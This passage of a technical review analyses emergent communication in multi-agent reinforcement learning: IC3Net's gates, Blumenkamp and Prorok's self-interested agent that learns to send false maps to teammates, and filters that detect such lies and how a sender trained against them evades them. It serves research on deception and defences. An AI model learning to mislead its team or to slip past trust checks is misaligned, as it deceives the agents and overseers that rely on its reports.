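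The instructions released with the code of Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) include a setting called `detach_gap`, set to 10. Its name suggests a stop-gradient every ten steps, a common way to limit how far back a recurrent network backpropagates. If the program detaches the hidden states at those steps, it also detaches the messages, since the hidden states are the messages. Derivatives would still pass from one agent to another between those steps, so the setting gives no reason to think that agents' messages are cut off from receivers' losses altogether.

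Another setting, `mean_ratio`, concerns the rewards. Two of the baselines have no communication, and their commands differ only in that the one with individual rewards sets `mean_ratio` to 0. The name suggests a mixture of the form

return used for agent j = ρ · (average return) + (1 − ρ) · (agent j's return)

where ρ is the `mean_ratio`. At ρ = 0 every agent would keep its own return, and at ρ = 1 all of them would get the average. A value in between would bring a little of the sender's return back into the training of its messages. With ten agents and ρ = 0.5, the receiver's return would have a weight of 0.55 in that training, and the sender's a weight of 0.05.

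### The coin game with a gate

The coin game shows how the two kinds of training interact. The sender opens its gate with probability q = 0.5. If the gate is closed, the receiver gets m = 0 and guesses at random, so both agents have an expected reward of 0. If the gate is open, with w = v = 1 and opposed interests, the receiver's expected reward is +0.462 and the sender's is −0.462.

The gate is a choice between two symbols, so its gradient is q(1 − q) times the difference in the sender's return:

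0.25 × (−0.462 − 0) = −0.116

The gate is open in half of the rounds. The weight w gets the receiver's gradient of 0.393 in those rounds, for an average of +0.197 over all rounds. The same update therefore makes the hint clearer and the sender less likely to send it.

A clearer hint means the sender loses more by opening the gate, up to a full point per round, so the gate closes faster. As it closes, fewer rounds train w, and the hint eventually stops improving. By the end of training, the sender could reveal the coin very clearly but almost never opens the gate.

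By contrast, when the sender's own return trained w, the sender eventually pointed to the wrong hand. Singh and colleagues mention sports teams that stay silent and teams that mislead their opponents with false signals, but in IC3Net the sender's return can't directly train a false signal.

A gated sender can still withhold messages selectively, like a car dealer who can't forge inspection reports but can choose which ones to show. Buyers who notice that a report is missing will treat it as bad news. IC3Net's receivers can also learn from silence, because their input shrinks when a gate closes.

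### What the predators earn

Predator-prey is the main task for testing the gate. Several predators start at random places on a grid and search for stationary prey. On the smallest grid, a predator sees only the cell it occupies. Each predator loses 0.05 points per step until it finds the prey, then stays there and earns a positive reward at every step.

Singh and colleagues define three versions of the reward with one formula:

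rᵢ = −0.05·δᵢ + (1 − δᵢ) · n^λ · 0.05 · |λ|

Here δᵢ has to be 1 while predator i is searching and 0 once it has found the prey, and n is the number of predators on the prey. The exponent λ is −1 in the competitive setting, 0 in the mixed setting and 1 in the cooperative setting. The formula as printed gives a predator on the prey no reward in the mixed setting, because |λ| is then zero, but the accompanying text gives it 0.05. Removing |λ| makes the formula agree with the text in all three settings:

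| Predators on the prey | Competitive | Mixed | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

When a second predator reaches the prey, the first one's reward per step halves in the competitive setting and doubles in the cooperative setting. In the mixed setting, a predator on the prey receives 0.05 points per step until the episode ends, which Singh and colleagues say happens when the last predator arrives. If its message brings the last predator there ten steps sooner, it loses 0.5 points. Mixed predators therefore have a small reason to stay silent once they have found the prey, although Singh and colleagues describe this setting as one in which communication brings neither loss nor benefit.

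### A prey that learns to keep quiet

To study the gate, Singh and colleagues also trained the prey as an agent. It used the same weights as the predators and earned 0.05 points per step until one of them reached it, then nothing. It couldn't move, so it could affect its reward only through its gate.

On a 5 × 5 grid, the prey learned to keep its gate closed in all three settings. The predators' gates depended on the reward:

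- Cooperative predators communicated almost all the time.
- Mixed predators communicated some of the time.
- Competitive predators rarely communicated, and did so mainly before they reached the prey.

The competitive predators' early messages make sense because sharing information can speed up the search for everyone. After a predator finds the prey, another message can only draw other predators to the prey. A competitive search task in StarCraft, on a 50 × 50 map, gave similar results.

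The prey took longest to learn silence when the predators cooperated, and at first it communicated along with them. The delay comes from the shared weights, because the cooperative predators' returns train the gate network to open while the prey's return trains the same network to close. Until the network learns to tell from the hidden state whether an agent is predator or prey, the updates from several predators outweigh those from one prey. In the mixed and competitive settings, the predators' returns also favour silence much of the time, so their updates conflict less with the prey's.

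The prey also receives the predators' messages, which enter its hidden state and so affect its gate decision. If the program doesn't detach messages, the prey's loss backpropagates through them and slightly trains the predators to send messages that help the prey decide when to stay silent.

This experiment is good evidence that a gate can learn from its own agent's reward, but it tests only how often gates open. The prey's hidden state may still reveal its position, since the prey observes its own location and the shared weights encode locations for cooperative predators that need to communicate them. While the gate was open early in training, the predators' losses also trained the prey's messages to help them find it. One could test whether the hidden state reveals the prey's position by forcing the trained prey's gate open and measuring how much sooner the predators arrive.

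### Messages and individual rewards work together

The main comparison includes two baselines without communication, one that trains all agents on the average of their rewards and one that trains each agent on its own reward. CommNet also trains on the average reward but lets agents exchange messages. For predator-prey, the table reports the average number of steps until all predators have reached the prey, in the mixed setting with 3, 5 and 10 predators. Episodes last at most 20, 40 or 80 steps, depending on the grid. For the traffic junction, it reports the share of episodes without a collision.

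| Model | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 | Easy junction | Medium junction | Hard junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages, average reward | 16.4 ± 0.5 | 28.0 ± 0.7 | 77.4 ± 0.8 | 30.2 ± 0.4% | 3.4 ± 0.5% | 47.0 ± 2.9% |
| No messages, individual rewards | 16.5 ± 0.1 | 28.1 ± 0.2 | 75.0 ± 1.4 | 29.8 ± 0.7% | 3.4 ± 0.5% | 35.0 ± 0.6% |
| CommNet | 9.1 ± 0.1 | 13.1 ± 0.01 | 76.5 ± 1.3 | 93.0 ± 4.2% | 54.3 ± 14.2% | 50.2 ± 3.5% |
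| IC3Net | 8.9 ± 0.02 | 13.0 ± 0.02 | 52.4 ± 3.4 | 93.0 ± 3.7% | 89.3 ± 2.5% | 72.4 ± 9.6% |

On the two smaller grids, messages roughly halve the number of steps, and the kind of reward makes almost no difference. On the largest grid, IC3Net needs 52.4 steps and CommNet 76.5.

IC3Net differs from CommNet in both its gate and its rewards, so either could explain this gap. Singh and colleagues separated the two effects by training agents with individual rewards and every gate fixed open. These agents took 50.2 ± 3.4 steps on the largest grid. The learned gate gave no measurable benefit, and the individual rewards account for the whole improvement over CommNet.

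But individual rewards and messages worked only in combination. Individual rewards without messages reduced the number of steps only from 77.4 to 75.0, and messages with the average reward reduced it only to 76.5.

The cross-agent gradient could explain this result. A mixed predator that has reached the prey gains no reward from helping the others, so training its messages on its own reward wouldn't produce useful directions. The predators still searching benefit from directions, and their losses train the messages. Each predator's return also mostly reflects its own search, so the training signal is less noisy than the average return of ten predators. The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, which would take another run with individual rewards, open gates and a stop-gradient on the messages.

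Also, the score measures episode length, which no predator is rewarded for shortening. An episode is short if the last predator arrives early, but each predator's reward depends on its own arrival time and rises if the last one is late. IC3Net's better score therefore doesn't show that every agent got better at maximising its own reward.

Singh and colleagues fixed IC3Net's gate open in the traffic junction task because preliminary tests had shown that cooperating agents nearly always communicate, and that they learn faster without a gate to train. This comparison so also isolates the effect of individual rewards, which raised success from 54.3% to 89.3% on the medium map and from 50.2% to 72.4% on the hard one, but had no effect on the easy map. Each car saw only its own location, which makes the task harder than the version with a 3 × 3 view. Agents without messages did better on the hard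 map than on the medium one because cars arrive less often there.

Individual rewards assign blame more precisely than a shared average. Each car in a collision loses 10 points. If two of ten cars collide, the average reward falls by 2 points, so a car that braked correctly somewhere else is penalised as much as the cars that crashed. With individual rewards, only the two that crashed lose points.

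At a junction, training messages on the receiver's reward alone loses little, because a collision penalizes both cars equally. The receiver's reward already reflects the sender's main reason for sending a warning, which is to avoid a collision. It omits the sender's interest in not being the car that brakes.

When cars couldn't communicate on the hard map, individual rewards led to a success rate of 35.0%, compared with 47.0% for the average reward. Singh and colleagues suggest that the average reward is a better indicator of overall performance in that case. Without messages, there is also no cross-agent gradient, so nothing in the training of a car with an individual reward accounts for the delays it causes other cars.

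### When the rewards are already shared

IC3Net's advantage over CommNet shrinks when agents' interests coincide. For the cooperative version of predator-prey, Singh and colleagues compared average rewards instead of steps. On the largest grid, IC3Net earned 21.1 ± 0.6 and CommNet 20.0 ± 0.6, while agents without messages earned less than 6. The number of agents alone therefore didn't cause CommNet's failure on the same grid in the mixed setting.

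The StarCraft results differ between tasks in a similar way. In two exploration tasks, ten medics search for an enemy medic under predator-prey rewards. In the combat task, ten marines fight three zealots, a stronger type of unit. The table lists the percentage of episodes won.

| Task | No messages, average reward | No messages, individual rewards | CommNet | IC3Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, 50 × 50 | 18.0 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 | 9.2 ± 3.1 | 64.2 ± 17.7 |
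| Exploration, 75 × 75 | 1.0 ± 0.2 | 9.0 ± 4.2 | 2.1 ± 0.3 | 17.0 ± 15.2 |
| Combat | 51.8 ± 3.0 | 74.6 ± 5.1 | 88.0 ± 7.2 | 87.4 ± 1.0 |

On the smaller exploration map, CommNet did worse than agents that couldn't communicate. In predator-prey, Singh and colleagues observed that CommNet's agents tended to gather in one place and explore from there, which wastes time when they should spread out. IC3Net won far more often, but its results varied so much between runs that its lead on the larger map is uncertain.

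In combat, IC3Net and CommNet performed equally well. Each marine receives a large bonus when the team wins, so even the individual rewards are mostly shared. The task also rewards staying together. A team that saw the full map and followed a simple rule of always attacking the closest enemy won 76.6% of the time.

### Attention behind the gate

IC3Net decides when an agent communicates, but its receivers still get a plain average. Das and colleagues replaced the average with TarMAC's attention and kept the rest of the architecture and training the same. They tested the combination in the mixed setting, with three runs per system:

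| Model | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 8.9 ± 0.02 | 13.0 ± 0.02 | 52.4 ± 3.4 |
| IC3Net with TarMAC | 8.3 ± 0.06 | 12.7 ± 0.08 | 41.7 ± 5.8 |
| IC3Net with TarMAC, two rounds | 7.2 ± 0.08 | not reported | 35.6 ± 4.0 |

Attention saved about 11 steps on the largest grid, and the second round of communication saved another 6. The second gain is less convincing because it is about the size of the variation in the results.

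The gate stops TarMAC's leakage only while an agent stays silent. Once the gate opens, rivals again receive the message and help train it. The mixed setting doesn't test Das and colleagues' claim that the combination is suitable for competition, because a predator there loses at most a few steps of reward by helping another.

### Replacing the learned gate with a rule

The score-function gradient makes the gate follow its owner's interests, but it is noisy. Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, replaced the learned gate with a fixed rule. Each agent's hidden state passes through a small layer and a softmax to produce a "belief", a list of eight probabilities. Agent i sends its message to agent j if

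Σₓ bᵢ(x) · log( bᵢ(x)/bⱼ(x) ) > ε

where bᵢ and bⱼ are the two agents' beliefs at the previous step. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Agents therefore communicate when they disagree by more than the threshold ε. Unlike IC3Net's gate, this one can be open for some receivers and closed for others.

Kaman compared the systems on mixed predator-prey, using five runs for IC3Net and the KL rule. An episode counts as a success if all predators reach the prey in time.

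| Model | 10 × 10, steps | 10 × 10, success | 20 × 20, steps | 20 × 20, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 39.98 | 0% | 80.00 | 0% |
| CommNet | 37.19 | 18% | 80.00 | 0% |
| IC3Net | 27.22 ± 0.36 | 88.6% | 75.31 ± 1.82 | 31% |
| KL rule, ε = 0.3 | 27.26 ± 0.44 | 84.7% | 74.21 ± 1.19 | 35% |
| KL rule, ε = 0.5 | 28.13 ± 1.06 | 87.4% | 73.84 ± 1.20 | 42% |

The rule did no better than the learned gate on the smaller grid. On the larger grid, it took 1.5 fewer steps at the best of the four thresholds tried, which is less than the variation between IC3Net's runs. The 11-point difference in success rate is more promising.

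A bigger concern is that IC3Net took 75.3 steps on the largest grid in Kaman's experiments, compared with 52.4 in the original ones. Kaman attributes the difference to unreported tuning. But CommNet also took longer on the smaller 10 × 10 grid, with 37.19 steps compared with 13.1 originally, so something more general about the training probably differs. IC3Net still beat CommNet on both grids, which supports the original finding that it performs better, though the size of its advantage remains in doubt.

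Kaman also argues that IC3Net's learned gate fluctuates too much during training. But on the largest grid, the communication rate varied less with the learned gate than with the KL rule at its best threshold, with reported standard deviations of 0.146 and 0.171.

The description of the rule has other problems. All beliefs start out uniform, so their divergence is zero and the gate would be closed at the first step, but according to Kaman the uniform beliefs make every agent communicate then. As described, the layer that produces the beliefs would also keep its random starting weights. It supposedly learns from the policy's loss, but the paper describes no use for beliefs other than the gate, which passes no gradient. Computing the divergence also requires both agents' beliefs, so either one program needs access to both or the agents must exchange beliefs before deciding whether to exchange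 messages.

When agents have conflicting interests, the rule takes away the sender's control of its gate, the only part of the communication system that served the sender. A prey that knows its own position would disagree most with predators that are still searching, so the rule would open the prey's gate to them. The predators' losses would then train the prey's messages, and the prey could no longer learn from its own reward to close the gate.

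## A self-interested sender on a shared differentiable channel

When interests conflict, an IC3Net agent can protect itself only by staying silent, because its own return doesn't directly train what its messages contain. Blumenkamp and Prorok removed that limit. They kept the channel differentiable, so derivatives still run from the receivers' actions back into the sender's weights, but multiplied those derivatives by the sender's advantage instead of the receivers'. Their sender learned to give its teammates false reports. In all three tasks, it earned more than twice as much when it could send messages as when it couldn't.

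### Messages passed along a graph

The agents move around a grid and can exchange messages when they are closer than a set distance. Drawing a line between every pair in range gives a graph, and a graph neural network passes numbers along its lines. At each time step:

1. Each agent's encoder turns the part of the grid it can see into a list of numbers, x. This list is its message.
2. Each agent adds up its neighbours' messages. It then passes on the sum, and its neighbours add up the sums they receive. This continues for a fixed number of hops.
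3. Each agent multiplies the total from each hop by a matrix of weights for that hop, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function.
4. A small network turns the outcome into probabilities for moving in one of four directions or waiting, and the program samples a move.

Before the nonlinear function, the calculation is

X′ = X·H₀ + S·X·H₁ + S²·X·H₂ + …

where X stacks all the messages, S has a 1 for every pair of agents in range and a 0 for every other pair, and Hₖ holds the weights for hop k. Suppose A, B and C stand in a line, with A and C out of each other's range, and their messages are 1, 2 and 4. A has its own 1 at hop 0 and gets B's 2 at hop 1. At hop 2 it gets 5, which is the sum B collected from A and C. C's message therefore reaches A through B, and A's error reaches C's encoder by the same route.

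In the standard version of this network, all agents share one set of weights. Blumenkamp and Prorok let agents have different weights, and deception depends on this. An agent's message x is also its own view of the grid, because its policy takes x as input at hop 0. If the agent starts to send false maps, it has to adjust its own matrices to keep reading x correctly, while its teammates go on reading x in the old way. It can falsify only its own report, because it passes on its neighbours' messages as a plain sum.

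### Two gradients that differ in one factor

The two training rules come with a short proof each. Let θ be the weights that a cooperative team shares, πⱼ the probability of the action agent j took, and Aᵢ the advantage of agent i, which a central critic estimates. The cooperative gradient for agent i is

gᵢ = E[ Aᵢ · Σⱼ ∂log πⱼ/∂θ ]

where j runs over all agents, including i. The program adds up gᵢ over the whole team. According to the first lemma, training on this sum converges with probability one to a local maximum of the agents' total expected return.

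The proof rearranges the sum until it looks like a problem with one agent. Each Aᵢ multiplies the same sum over j, so the total is

E[ (Σᵢ Aᵢ) · (Σⱼ ∂log πⱼ/∂θ) ]

As in CommNet, the agents' log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the joint action. Their advantages add up to the advantage of a hypothetical single agent that earns everyone's rewards. The result is the ordinary policy gradient for that agent. A known theorem then guarantees convergence if the policy is differentiable, the updates are slow enough and the critic has a form compatible with the policy.

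The second lemma concerns one self-interested agent n with its own weights θₙ, while the rest of the team keeps fixed weights. Its gradient is

gₙ = E[ Aₙ · Σⱼ ∂log πⱼ/∂θₙ ]

The same proof holds with agent n's reward in place of the summed reward, so training converges to a local maximum of agent n's own return.

The term with j = n trains the agent's movements, and the other terms train its messages. Suppose the agent's task is to reach new cells before others do, and it falsely reports that the north of the map is already covered. A teammate turns south, and the agent collects the untouched cells in the north. The agent's advantage is positive, so the update makes the teammate's turn more likely. Because the teammate's weights are fixed, the update can do this only by changing the message, which makes the false report more effective. IC3Net's summed losses would have multiplied the log-probability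 of the teammate's turn by the teammate's own advantage, which is negative here, and made the report less effective.

Fixing the teammates' weights does not block gradients the way a stop-gradient on the message would. The program still backpropagates through the teammates' networks to reach the message, then updates only the sender's weights, so it needs access to the teammates' networks during training. Lin and colleagues argue that such access is justifiable only in fully cooperative settings, because agents with independent objectives would keep their strategies private. The self-interested agent here is trained using exact information about how its teammates react to messages, which an outsider joining the channel would not have.

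The lemmas guarantee that each gradient targets the intended return, but they don't show whether the messages will be true. The experiments also use PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy, so the theorem's conditions probably don't hold exactly.

### Why the sender needs its own weights

Suppose every agent in the team is self-interested, but they all share the weights θ. Each agent n computes its selfish gradient with respect to θ, and the program applies all of them:

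Σₙ E[ Aₙ · Σⱼ ∂log πⱼ/∂θ ] = E[ (Σₙ Aₙ) · (Σⱼ ∂log πⱼ/∂θ) ]

The cooperative rule's gᵢ is already agent i's selfish gradient, taken with respect to the shared weights. Blumenkamp and Prorok's cooperative algorithm computes one such gradient per agent and adds them up, which gives the team gradient from the first lemma. A team of selfish agents with one set of weights would therefore train exactly like a cooperative team.

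In a version of the coin game with one shared weight, u = 1, the sender earns −0.5 times what the receiver earns. The derivative with respect to u is +0.786 for the receiver's return and −0.393 for the sender's. These sum to +0.393, so the hints become clearer, as they would in a team that maximises its total return. If the sender had its own weight, its update would be −0.197 and it would withdraw the hint.

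The result requires each agent to differentiate its return with respect to every copy of the weights. If each agent used only its own copy, the gradients in the coin game would sum to −0.197 + 0.393 = +0.197, which is half the team gradient. Adding an index number to each agent's input would let the network represent a deceptive sender, but training would still favour deception only if it raised the total return.

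### Train the team, freeze it, add the sender

Blumenkamp and Prorok therefore train in stages. They first train a cooperative team with shared weights. Then they freeze those weights, replace one agent with a self-interested one that has its own weights, and train only that agent. In a second version of this stage, the self-interested agent can't send messages to the others. Finally, they resume training the team with the self-interested agent present.

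They use three tasks:

- **Coverage:** Six agents explore a 24 × 24 grid with obstacles in 40% of the cells. An agent earns 1 for entering a cell that no agent has visited.
- **Split coverage:** A wall with a one-cell gap divides the grid in two. Six agents start on the left, but only new cells on the right earn a reward.
- **Path planning:** In a 12 × 12 warehouse, 16 agents each have to reach a goal of their own, and only one agent fits in a cell. An agent earns 1 for every step it spends on its goal, out of 50 steps. It doesn't see where the others are.

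The table gives the average return per agent.

| Task and agent | Team alone, messages | Team alone, no messages | Self-interested agent sends | Self-interested agent can't send | After the team adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, team | 67.1 ± 2.8 | 63.2 ± 5.9 | 45.6 ± 5.2 | 58.6 ± 2.3 | 60.8 ± 2.7 |
| Coverage, self-interested | – | – | 103.7 ± 21.1 | 45.5 ± 10.0 | 32.9 ± 13.3 |
| Split, team | 52.9 ± 0.5 | 38.9 ± 11.0 | 34.8 ± 3.0 | 47.5 ± 1.9 | 50.8 ± 1.4 |
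| Split, self-interested | – | – | 90.9 ± 15.0 | 27.6 ± 9.4 | 10.4 ± 6.8 |
| Paths, team | 29.1 ± 6.0 | 22.4 ± 6.6 | 8.9 ± 4.3 | 28.0 ± 6.6 | 27.1 ± 5.0 |
| Paths, self-interested | – | – | 37.7 ± 10.1 | 17.8 ± 19.8 | 5.6 ± 13.8 |

In the coverage task, the self-interested agent earns 103.7 with messages and 45.5 without them. Without messages it does worse than its average teammate, so selfish movement alone gives it no advantage.

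In split coverage, the self-interested agent's extra reward comes from its five teammates: it gains 63 cells, and they lose 63 or 64 between them. Together, the six agents earn about 265 whether or not the self-interested agent can send messages, and also after the team adapts. The episodes are long enough for the agents to visit nearly every cell, so messages change only who gets there first.

The self-interested agent does much more damage in path planning. It spends 20 more steps on its goal, while its 15 teammates each spend about 19 fewer on theirs, a total loss of 287 steps, or about 14 for each step the agent gains. The agent isn't rewarded for this damage, but its gradient includes no penalty for it either.

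The standard deviations in the table describe differences between 100 test episodes, so they don't measure variation between training runs. The averages for the team alone seem to cover five agents, not six, because six agents earning 52.9 each in split coverage would have visited 317 cells, and the right half of the grid has at most 288. If they do cover five, part of the team's loss when a silent self-interested agent joins comes from having another agent on the map.

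Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, reran the coverage task with the released code and added a control in which the trained self-interested agent chose its own movements but had to send correct messages. The team then did about as well as when the agent sent nothing. Most of the drop in the team's performance therefore came from the agent's false messages rather than from its movements.

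### Decoding the messages

The messages are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning, so Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder to translate them back into maps. They recorded 50,000 pairs of observations and messages from cooperative agents. The decoder reconstructs each observation from its message, and training reduces the difference between the reconstruction and the original observation.

The decoder recovered observations well from cooperative agents' messages that were not in its training data. From the self-interested agent's messages, it produced maps that didn't match what the agent had seen. These maps showed the wrong cells as visited in the coverage tasks and a false goal in path planning.

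A poor reconstruction doesn't prove that the agent lied, because the decoder has learned only the cooperative agents' code. An agent that reported the truth in a new code would look just as inaccurate. But the teammates also know only the old code, so a message that decodes to a false map is likely to mislead them as well. Results from a second decoder, which reconstructs each receiver's picture of the total area covered so far, support this. Those pictures also became wrong when the self-interested agent's messages were switched on.

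Messages could also do damage simply because they are garbled. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, compared both kinds of bad message in a separate task, where agents classify something that each of them only partly sees. A faulty agent, whose messages served no goal, lowered its teammates' accuracy from 75.0% to 74.2%. An agent that had trained its messages to make the team fail lowered it to 50.2%. Unlike in the coverage task, that agent's goal was the opposite of the team's, but the gap suggests that garbling alone wouldn't cause losses as large as those in the table above.

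### When there is nothing to compete for

Blumenkamp and Prorok also tested whether the sender deceives others when it gains nothing by doing so. They put the self-interested agent alone in the left half of a divided map and the team in the right half. All the agents could still communicate, but neither side could reach the other's cells. Letting the self-interested agent send messages made no difference to any agent's return. When they moved it to the right half with the team, the gap between returns with and without its messages reappeared.

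The second lemma explains this. If a teammate's action has no effect on the sender's return, the average of Aₙ · ∂log πⱼ/∂θₙ is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves an average gradient unchanged. Training therefore doesn't push the messages toward truth or falsehood.

The messages could still have become inaccurate by accident, because the sender also uses its encoder to choose its own movements, and its training doesn't take into account whether teammates can read the encoder's output. The team's return stayed level, so any loss of accuracy did no visible harm.

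Deception in these experiments therefore requires that the sender's return train the messages through the receivers' actions, and that the receivers be able to take something the sender wants. The agent received no reward for misleading others. Blumenkamp and Prorok describe such agents as not adversarial by design, only programmed to disregard other agents' rewards.

The experiments don't show that deception requires a differentiable channel. The silent version removes the messages, so it can't separate the effect of sending them from the effect of backpropagating through them. A sender that sampled its messages and reinforced them with its own return would have the same incentive to lie, and in the coin game it gets nearly the same average update. A run with the same frozen team and rewards, but with the score-function gradient for the messages, would separate the two effects.

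### The side that trains last wins

After the team adapted, the self-interested agent's return in the coverage task fell from 103.7 to 32.9, which is less than the 45.5 it earned when it couldn't send messages. The other two tasks had the same pattern.

The coin game with opposed interests reproduces this. Both weights start at 1, and the receiver is frozen at v = 1. Training the sender on its own return then lowers w without limit. At w = −3, the receiver guesses correctly only 4.7% of the time and the sender's expected return is +0.905. Next, the sender is frozen and the receiver is trained. Because the sender can no longer change how it lies, its hints are as informative as an honest sender's, and the receiver learns to reverse them. At v = −1, the receiver guesses correctly 95.3% of the time and the sender's return is −0.905, whereas silence would have given it 0.

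The team in the coverage task may have learned to read the false maps in the same way, or to ignore them. It may also have changed its own messages, which would leave the self-interested agent worse informed because that agent had learned to read the old code. Piazza and Behzadan found some evidence for such a change. They kept the self-interested agent fixed during this stage, and afterwards a message filter trained on the team's old messages no longer worked, probably because the new messages differed too much from the old ones.

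Each stage measures how well one side can do against an opponent that can't respond. Garrido-Merchán contrasts two ways of studying such a channel. A game theorist asks whether informative messages are an equilibrium, meaning that no agent would gain by changing its behaviour alone. A reinforcement learning researcher asks whether gradient descent will learn to use the channel. Training against a frozen team addresses only the second kind of question, and Blumenkamp and Prorok leave equilibria, training both sides together and larger numbers of selfish agents to future work. If both sides kept learning, deception might stabilise, disappear or cycle as it does in the coin game.

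*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) offers some evidence about conflicting interests from a simpler setting, a modified sender-receiver game that ranges from cooperation to competition. Communication emerged in proportion to how far the agents' interests agreed, and standard learning algorithms were enough to produce it when interests only partly conflicted. A self-interested agent in the coverage task also shares some interests with its team, since neither gains when two agents search the same area. If the receivers had kept learning, the agent might have ended up sending messages that were partly true.

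### Receivers that check before they trust

A receiver can also respond to lies without retraining, by giving suspicious messages less weight. Mitchell and colleagues designed a filter that relies on nearby agents seeing overlapping parts of the map. Each receiver compares the messages it gets with one another and with the senders' positions, estimates how likely each sender is to be truthful, and multiplies that sender's message by the estimate.

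They repeated the coverage task with six agents and this filter. The table shows the share of the map each agent had covered by the end.

| Self-interested agent trained | Filter in use | Average teammate | Self-interested agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | No | 10.0% | 43.1% |
| Without the filter | Yes | 17.0% | 13.6% |
| With the filter | Yes | 13.4% | 31.0% |

The first row confirms the original result with a somewhat different network. These messages also slowed the whole search. After 58 steps the agents had covered 44.5% of the map, about the same as agents that moved at random, while a fully cooperative team had covered 71.9%.

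With the filter, too, the side that trained last did better. The filter removed the self-interested agent's advantage if the agent had not trained with it, but an agent that had trained with it still covered more than twice as much as its average teammate. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that no filter can catch every lie without also rejecting honest messages, because a capable sender can make its messages look as cooperative as necessary.

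Piazza and Behzadan check the sender's actions instead. In their version, messages contain the sender's observation in readable form. The receiver uses its own critic to compare the action the sender took with the best action for the observation it reported, and counts the message as consistent if

maxₐ′ A(o, a′) − A(o, a) ≤ ρ

where o is the reported observation, a the action the sender took and ρ a threshold. An agent that reports the north as covered and then walks north gives itself away. Unlike the filter they compared it with, this check still worked after the team had adapted. It distrusted honest agents more often than it trusted the dishonest one, though, and the self-interested agent had trained without it. A sender that trained against the check could choose lies that fit its movements.

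### Predators that the prey can overhear

In all the experiments described so far, the liar is one of the receivers' teammates. Vanneste, Van Wijnsberghe and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put the opponents outside the team and let them overhear its messages. Two predators chase two prey. Each predator has to get close to one particular prey, but only its partner knows which one, so the predators have to tell each other. The prey try to stay away from the predators assigned to them.

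The predators learn with a version of DIAL in which a small separate network produces the messages, each a single number. One predator's Q-value error trains the network that produced its partner's message. The predators share their weights and a team reward. Vanneste and colleagues also left out DIAL's noise unit, so the messages stay continuous after training.

The prey are ordinary Q-learners with separate weights. In the public version of the game, they receive the predators' messages as part of their observations, but derivatives of the prey's errors don't flow back through those messages. Otherwise, the prey's errors would have trained the predators to tell the prey who was chasing them.

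Lin and colleagues describe DIAL as restricted to fully cooperative settings. This game has opponents, but the gradient passes only between partners with the same reward, so the description still holds for the gradient.

All agents in this game kept learning at the same time. The table shows the predators' reward over five training runs. Values closer to zero are better.

| Version | Average during training | Average of each run's peak |
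|---|---|---|
| Each predator sees its own target | −50.93 | −18.6 |
| Private messages | −64.49 | −17.6 |
| Public messages | −129.20 | −24.0 |
| No messages | −119.81 | −43.6 |

Private messages were almost as good as seeing the target directly. On average, public messages were no better than no messages, and the small difference between the two is well within the variation of the results. Vanneste and colleagues point to the peaks, where public messages did clearly better than none, but the averages are the better guide to how the two teams fared against each other. A peak is the best moment of a run, and since the prey were also changing, it may reflect a time when they were playing badly.

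The predators developed a clear code in both versions, with one kind of message for each target. They kept using it in the public version even though it gave them away, because DIAL's gradient measures how a message changes the partner's predicted Q-values but not how it changes the prey's movements. When the prey escape, the predators' reward drops and their Q-values fall, but no derivative connects the escape to the message that made it possible. Training therefore could not directly push the predators toward vaguer, safer messages.

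Two kinds of gradient could supply the missing connection. The first is the self-interested gradient from the second lemma. It would multiply the log-probability of the prey's actions by the predators' advantage, which would train messages to misdirect the prey. These prey pick the action with the highest Q-value, so using this gradient would require prey with a stochastic policy, or a model of one.

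The second trains the messages to be unreadable. *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (2016) trains a sender and a receiver together to reduce the receiver's error in reconstructing a text and to increase an eavesdropper's error. The eavesdropper's loss does reach the sender, but with its sign reversed, which pushes the sender away from messages that help the eavesdropper. The sender and receiver also have a key, which the predators don't. Unless the predators share some information that the prey lack, the prey could learn to read any code that a predator's partner can read.

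## The signaling gradient: persuading a receiver with other interests

A self-interested sender can mislead a team indefinitely if the team has stopped learning, but a receiver that is still learning can learn to ignore the sender's messages. Lin and colleagues' 2023 work on information design trains a sender whose messages serve its own interests but still give the receiver a reason to follow them. The method combines a gradient based on the sender's return with a constraint based on the receiver's return.

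### A letter that the recruiter can ignore

Economists distinguish two direct ways to influence a self-interested agent. In mechanism design, the designer offers the agent rewards, and in information design, the designer tells it things it doesn't know. The agent can ignore information, so information design works only if the agent benefits from acting on what it is told.

The standard example is a professor who writes recommendation letters. Suppose there are 90 students, 30 strong and 60 weak, and only the professor knows which are which. A recruiter earns +1 for hiring a strong student and −1 for hiring a weak one. The professor earns +1 for every student hired.

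| Students recommended | Recruiter's best response | Professor earns | Recruiter earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hire nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 30 strong | Hire all 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 strong and 24 weak | Hire all 54 | 54 | 6 |
| 30 strong and 36 weak | Hire nobody | 0 | 0 |

The professor does best by recommending just under half of the weak students. The professor then earns almost 2/3 per student and the recruiter almost nothing, whereas with honest letters, each would earn 1/3.

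The classical analysis, Bayesian persuasion, assumes that the professor publishes a rule for writing letters in advance and commits to it. Without commitment, the professor gains by recommending every weak student, because one more letter doesn't change how the recruiter reads letters. A recruiter who expects this ignores all the letters. Lin and colleagues drop the commitment assumption and argue that repeated interaction during training lets the sender build credibility.

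### DIAL's altruistic sender

Lin and colleagues consider DIAL the closest earlier method to theirs. They call its design altruistic because the sender in effect helps the receiver evaluate its situation. They argue that it therefore suits full cooperation but perhaps not mixed-motive settings, where the agents' interests partly conflict.

In the letter game, for example, DIAL updates the professor's letters using the recruiter's reward but not the professor's own. It would train the professor to write the same letters even if the professor lost a point for every hire instead of gaining one.

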